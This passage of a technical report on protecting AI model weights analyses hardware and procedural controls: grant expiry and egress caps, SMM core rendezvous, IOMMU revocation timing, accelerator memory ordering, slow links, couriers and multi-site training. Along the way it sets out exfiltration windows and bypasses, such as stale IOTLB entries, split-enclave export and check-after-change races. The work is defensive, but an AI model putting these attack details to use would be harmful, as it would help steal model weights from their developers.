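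The weakness is that the first misuse succeeds. With a five-minute expiry and a link of 50 gigabytes a second, an attacker could export a 1-terabyte model 15 times before the right expired. An egress cap of about 33 megabytes a second would limit the loss to 1 per cent of the model per grant. But a legitimate copy of the whole model would then take more than eight hours and a hundred grants, so engineers would soon ask for an exception to the cap.

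Monitoring has to work within the same few minutes, and the records may not be clear enough. Leon found that Google's console groups requests made with any deleted API key under one "unknown" label. An investigator cannot tell from that label whether a request came from a thief or from a forgotten program that still uses an old key.

Short expiry with monitoring suits writes to a staging area, where a later check can still reject the result, and small exports under a strict cap. It is a poor choice for a full copy of the weights. If urgent transfers are common, the developer can pay more approvers to be on call, which costs more than granting access on request but withholds access until one of them has responded.

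## Hardware designs that keep the right closed, and their costs

The grant procedure for moving weights depends on the enforcement point's own software, so an attacker who takes over that machine can ignore the procedure. Some hardware still enforces a safe order of events, either by stopping every other processor core before a right takes effect or by fully withdrawing one party's access before the next step begins. A developer can also make the only link out of the store too slow for bulk export, so that there is no change in permissions for an attacker to exploit.

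### Stopping every core first

The SMM_BWP setting closed the Intel firmware race by blocking writes to the flash chip until every core was in SMM. NCC Group's *A Rendezvous with System Management Interrupts* describes how UEFI firmware brings the cores there:

1. An interrupt sends one core into SMM.
2. That core chooses a lead core and interrupts it.
3. The lead core enters SMM and interrupts the remaining cores, which save their state and follow.
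4. Once every core has arrived, the lead core runs the handler while the others wait.

A core that is busy with another urgent interrupt may arrive late. NCC Group assumes this is why the time for one repeated request varied much more with four cores running than with one. The chip stays closed until the last core arrives, so a late core does not weaken the protection.

In *Performance Implications of System Management Mode*, Delgado and Karavanic (2013) measured how long such interrupts last and how they affect a computer. In *Want Predictable GPU Execution?*, Wagle, Tong and colleagues found them while investigating unexplained delays on a workstation with 16 cores and a GPU. The times below cover all the time spent in SMM, including the handler's work, so gathering the cores accounts for only part of each.

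| Visit to SMM | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entering and leaving SICE, a system that uses SMM to isolate programs | 67 microseconds | Cited by Delgado and Karavanic |
| Short interrupts generated by the chipset | Up to 110 microseconds | Delgado and Karavanic |
| Limit above which an Intel test tool gives a warning | 150 microseconds | Delgado and Karavanic |
| Longest interrupts found in one PC's existing firmware | 5 milliseconds or more | Delgado and Karavanic |
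| Delays on the GPU workstation | About 1.3 milliseconds, at worst 21 | Wagle and colleagues |

### What the pauses do to running work

Entering SMM stops the operating system and every program on the machine's processor cores. Each core loses the same amount of time, so a 21-millisecond pause on 16 cores wastes about a third of a second of processor time.

Delgado and Karavanic modified a PC's firmware to set the length of each pause. When pauses took up 100 milliseconds of every second, compiling the Linux kernel took 10.8 per cent longer, which is close to the share of time lost. Programs that depend on timing were affected more. Sound through a USB headset was clearly distorted with pauses of 20 milliseconds. With one-second pauses, USB speakers stopped playing because their driver treated the delay as a hardware fault. Virtual machines could lose control for 10 to 26 milliseconds when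 individual pauses lasted 5 milliseconds.

The pauses are also hard to diagnose. Wagle and colleagues first suspected NVIDIA's software when some GPU tasks that normally finished in tens of microseconds took over a millisecond. They then noticed that unrelated programs on other cores froze at the same times. The firmware was interrupting the machine about six times a second, most likely to control the fans, and the long delays disappeared when the fans ran constantly at full speed.

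One such pause for each change to a weight store would hardly matter, even at 21 milliseconds. But the cores must stay stopped while the right is in use, and the 20-second export in the earlier examples lasts more than 130,000 times the 150-microsecond limit. This suggests that the design suits very small writes, such as changing the 32-byte reference to the current version of the weights.

Even a small write can be slow if the protected memory is slow. A Linux kernel change, *efi* (Siewior, 2021), turned off firmware services on versions of Linux meant for time-critical work. Firmware calls that read or set the clock had taken around 10 milliseconds, and another developer had warned that saving a setting could take longer if the firmware had to erase part of a flash chip. These times are for firmware calls in general rather than SMM specifically.

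Splitting a long job into short pauses reduces the disruption but can bring back a race. *EPA-RIMM* (Delgado and Karavanic, 2018) describes a system that enters SMM to check whether malware has altered the operating system's memory. The system divides each check into small tasks so that no single pause lasts too long. In one of the paper's examples, a block of memory has four parts, and an attacker alters the second part after the first three have passed. The fourth part also passes, so the system reports the whole block as unchanged. It detects the alteration only when it next checks the second part.

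A single long pause would have prevented this change-after-check race. A weight store could presumably have the same flaw if it hashed a model in short pauses while the file was still writable.

### Faulty firmware and devices that keep running

Stopping the other cores protects the right only if the code that runs during the pause is sound. Pey (2024), in *Enumerating System Management Interrupts*, calls System Management Mode (SMM) code an ideal target for malware. A supplier could also ship firmware that an attacker had already altered. Pey wanted to list the interrupts a running PC responds to and compare them with the supplier's list, so that an owner could spot an unexpected one.

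Entering SMM stops only the processor cores. Network cards, disks and GPUs can still read and write memory directly, as with the flaw in Intel's flash module, so a design that relies on stopping all other activity has to restrict these devices separately.

### How an IOMMU withdraws access

The IOMMU, the component that some motherboards had failed to set up properly at startup, sits between the devices and main memory. The operating system gives it a map of the memory pages that each device may use. When a device tries to access an address, the IOMMU looks it up in the map and translates it into a physical address. If the map has no entry for it, the request fails. *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection* (Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that this guards against faulty devices as well as malicious ones.

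Looking up every address in the map would be slow, so the IOMMU keeps copies of recent entries in a small cache called the IOTLB. Withdrawing access therefore takes two actions, as when a network card receives data:

1. The operating system adds a page of memory to the card's map.
2. The card writes the incoming data to that page.
3. The operating system removes the page from the map.
4. The operating system makes the IOTLB discard its copy of the entry.
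5. The operating system uses the data and later reuses the page for something else.

In strict mode, the operating system finishes step 4 before it starts step 5. In deferred mode, it moves straight to step 5 and clears the outdated cached entries later, in batches. Until then, the map shows that the card's access has ended, but the card can still reach the page through the cached entry. If the operating system has since put a password there, a malicious card can read it. *GMEM* (2023), a paper on managing memory for devices, calls this a timing window and says that Linux's batching is less secure than strict mode.

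The card was entitled to its access at first, but the revocation came late, as it did when Google's deleted keys kept working. This differs from a grant-before-check race or a flaw in the check. The card can reach only the memory that its cached entries cover. If 200 outdated entries each cover a 4-kibibyte page, a common size, the card can still reach about 800 kilobytes. That is a negligible part of a large model, but enough to hold more than 25,000 256-bit encryption keys.

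### The price of strict withdrawal

Linux offers the deferred mode because strict mode slows fast devices. Each removal makes the processor wait for the IOTLB, and a fast network card may need a very large number every second.

Much of this overhead may come from how the software is written. *GMEM* compared drivers that all followed the strict policy on a 40-gigabit-per-second Intel network card. The redesigned driver, which ran on FreeBSD, received data 54 per cent faster than Linux's strict driver and used 32 per cent less processor time. When sending, both came close to the card's full speed, but the redesigned driver used 45 per cent less processor time. Some of the difference may come from the operating systems rather than the drivers.

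The redesigned driver also clears IOTLB entries in batches, but *GMEM* reports that this does not weaken security. In principle, batching is safe if the system does not reuse any page in the batch until the IOTLB has discarded all the entries. The operating system then has to set aside more memory, but no device keeps access to a page after it has been reused.

Faster links make the IOTLB a bottleneck. According to the summary of a 2024 talk at Netdev, a conference on Linux networking, throughput was up to 20 per cent lower with an IOMMU than without one. That comparison does not show how much of the loss deferred mode would recover. For one export of a 1-terabyte model, a 20 per cent drop would lengthen the transfer from 20 seconds to 25. A developer can easily accept that delay for a rare transfer, and so has little reason to use deferred mode on a machine that handles weights.

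The talk's summary suggests larger IOTLB entries as one remedy, since fewer would be needed to cover the same memory. But larger entries would make late revocation more dangerous. If each entry covered 2 mebibytes, the same 200 outdated entries would leave about 420 megabytes exposed instead of 800 kilobytes.

### Ways around the IOMMU

An IOMMU enforces whatever map it receives, so a mistake in the map or in its timing defeats it. *IOTLB-SC* (2022), a study of information leaks through the IOTLB, attributes the earlier attacks to misconfigured IOMMUs or flawed software. In one, a malicious device added its own entries to the map during startup, before the firmware had switched the IOMMU on. In another, a device abused a feature that lets trusted devices translate addresses themselves. The IOMMU let its requests through because the device had marked them as already translated.

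An IOMMU can grant or revoke access only to whole pages, so a device with a right to one item can also reach anything else stored on the same page. A weight store should therefore never keep a key on a page that it shares with a device.

Feng et al. (2024) argue that the complicated set-up creates openings for malicious devices. They report that current trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas for sensitive programs, either avoid the ordinary IOMMU or do not rely on it alone. Designers do this partly to avoid losing performance and partly to keep the amount of trusted code small.

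### Closing memory before decrypting the weights

AI models run on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs, inside a server called the host that has its own processor and operating system. The accelerator has to decrypt the weights to use them because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes, methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large AI models. An attacker who controls the host could wait for the weights to be decrypted and then copy them from the accelerator's memory.

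The draft by Thiergart and colleagues prevents this by requiring the accelerator to revoke the host's access to the memory before decrypting incoming data, and to finish re-encrypting the data before restoring that access.

| Step | Host's access to the memory | Data in the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The host delivers the encrypted weights | Open | Encrypted |
| 2. The accelerator revokes the host's access | Closed | Encrypted |
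| 3. The accelerator decrypts the weights and runs the model | Closed | Readable |
| 4. The accelerator encrypts whatever will leave | Closed | Encrypted |
| 5. The accelerator restores the host's access | Open | Encrypted |

The memory is never open to the host while it contains readable data. If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, the host could read the weights until the revocation took effect. If steps 4 and 5 were swapped, it could read whatever the accelerator had not yet encrypted. By inference, step 2 must also clear any cached permissions, or the accelerator would have the same weakness as an IOMMU in deferred mode. Readable weights kept in the accelerator for the next request must be in memory that the host can never open.

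The accelerator has to control this memory itself. Under the draft, the host cannot override the accelerator's settings even with administrator rights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar arrangement, in which the host only passes along data that it cannot read. A separate service holds the decryption key and releases it only after the accelerator proves, with a signed report, which code it is running. An attacker on the host who wins a race to copy the incoming file gets only an encrypted version.

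The order itself should add little time. Suppose an accelerator loads a 1-terabyte model in 1-gigabyte blocks and needs 1 millisecond to revoke access to each. The thousand revocations would add one second to a 20-second load. The wait for suitable chips is a greater drawback. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that manufacturers must include them before finalising a chip's design. They tell AI developers to negotiate with manufacturers at that stage, then test a sample of the finished chips to confirm that the host cannot read the protected memory.

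### Gaps in current accelerators

Some accelerators already offer part of this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite NVIDIA's H100 as a GPU with built-in support for confidential computing, but according to the draft, current commercial chips do not meet its requirements.

On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor. The draft calls for the accelerator to control both. Schlüter and Shinde broke AMD's version of such an environment by exploiting a gap during its initialisation, which suggests that a similar flaw in the host's processor could expose the weights on a GPU even if the GPU itself worked as designed.

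Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. An accelerator holds unencrypted weights while it computes, so someone who can open the machine and probe the chip may not need to defeat the access controls. The draft calls for tamper protection wherever unencrypted data exists, which could include erasing the data when the chip detects an intrusion.

Current chips also lack a defence against a host that combines permitted operations to move weights into an output it may read. The accelerator could follow the ordering rule and still release the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 in which the accelerator's firmware verifies the sequence of tasks. The other is to combine many small operations into a few larger programs and check in advance that these cannot leak data, even when run one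 after another. A developer could do this without the manufacturer's help, but the software would be more complicated. In their draft, they leave open whether either method is feasible for training and running real models.

### A link that is always slow

If a weight store's only outgoing link is permanently slow, there is no export switch whose timing an attacker could exploit. The draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave each weight enclave, a limit that still holds if monitoring misses a theft. The enclave sits inside a larger protected network with no outside connections, so weights that left the enclave would still have to cross a second boundary.

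The draft doesn't specify the size of the cap. At an illustrative 10 megabytes a second, exporting a 1-terabyte model takes about 28 hours. The table also shows lower caps and how much ordinary text each cap could carry, assuming 4 bytes per token.

| Cap per second | Time to export 1 terabyte | Tokens of text per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes | 28 hours | 2.5 million |
| 1 megabyte | 12 days | 250,000 |
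| 100 kilobytes | 116 days | 25,000 |
| 10 kilobytes | 3.2 years | 2,500 |

An enclave that sends out only text could probably work with a cap well below 10 megabytes a second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce outgoing data, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, and moving systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave.

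The protection also depends on the limit being fixed. If an administrator can raise it from a settings page, the developer has to guard that setting against the same races. A developer with several enclaves should add their caps together, because an attacker with access to five copies of the model could take a different fifth from each and finish in under 6 hours.

Encryption keys or a description of a valuable research method would still fit under the cap on outgoing data. The draft also treats a model's outputs as sensitive, because someone who collects enough of them can train an imitation on them. The cap doesn't stop bad writes, because those are incoming data, so even a store with a very slow link needs a secure procedure for changing the weights.

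### Encrypted drives and the people who carry them

The draft requires larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media, which can still be fast. A courier carrying 20 terabytes of drives on a 10-hour journey moves an average of 556 megabytes a second, more than 50 times the illustrative cap, though none of the data is usable until the courier arrives.

Using the drive still requires a temporary grant, because somebody has to allow a machine inside the enclave to write to it. By inference, a drive port that opened as soon as someone filed a request would have the same grant-before-check race as a network switch that opened this way. However, an attacker would now need someone in the room. The draft requires at least two people with its highest clearance to be there at all times, and one of them must escort any visitor.

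A drive can also go missing, and an insider can copy it or swap it for another. Encryption protects the contents only while the thief does not have the key, so the same person should not handle both the drive and the key. It would be safer to encrypt the drive with a key that only the destination's accelerators can use, though this too is an inference. The courier could then lose the drive without revealing the weights, but an insider who controlled the receiving machines might still misuse the weights.

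### Training across several sites

The draft most burdens developers who want to train one model in several places, because each enclave has to fit in one facility and cannot connect directly to the others. In distributed training, the sites repeatedly exchange updates to each copy's weights, and these updates can be as large as the weights themselves.

A link limited to 10 megabytes a second could send about 26 one-terabyte updates in a 30-day month. A training run that exchanged updates every 10 seconds would need to send nearly 260,000. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites "may prove infeasible under this constraint" or may need very different methods. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media.

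The draft leaves open whether the rule has to be this strict. The rule rests on a doubt that any long-distance link can withstand the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. Elsewhere in the protected network, the draft allows links between facilities if each has at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. These devices fail closed, so such a link stops whenever one of them breaks down, and the draft does not yet include a way to provide backups. If security specialists came to trust such links for weights, developers could train across sites again, but the enclaves would then need an outgoing connection fast enough to carry a whole model.
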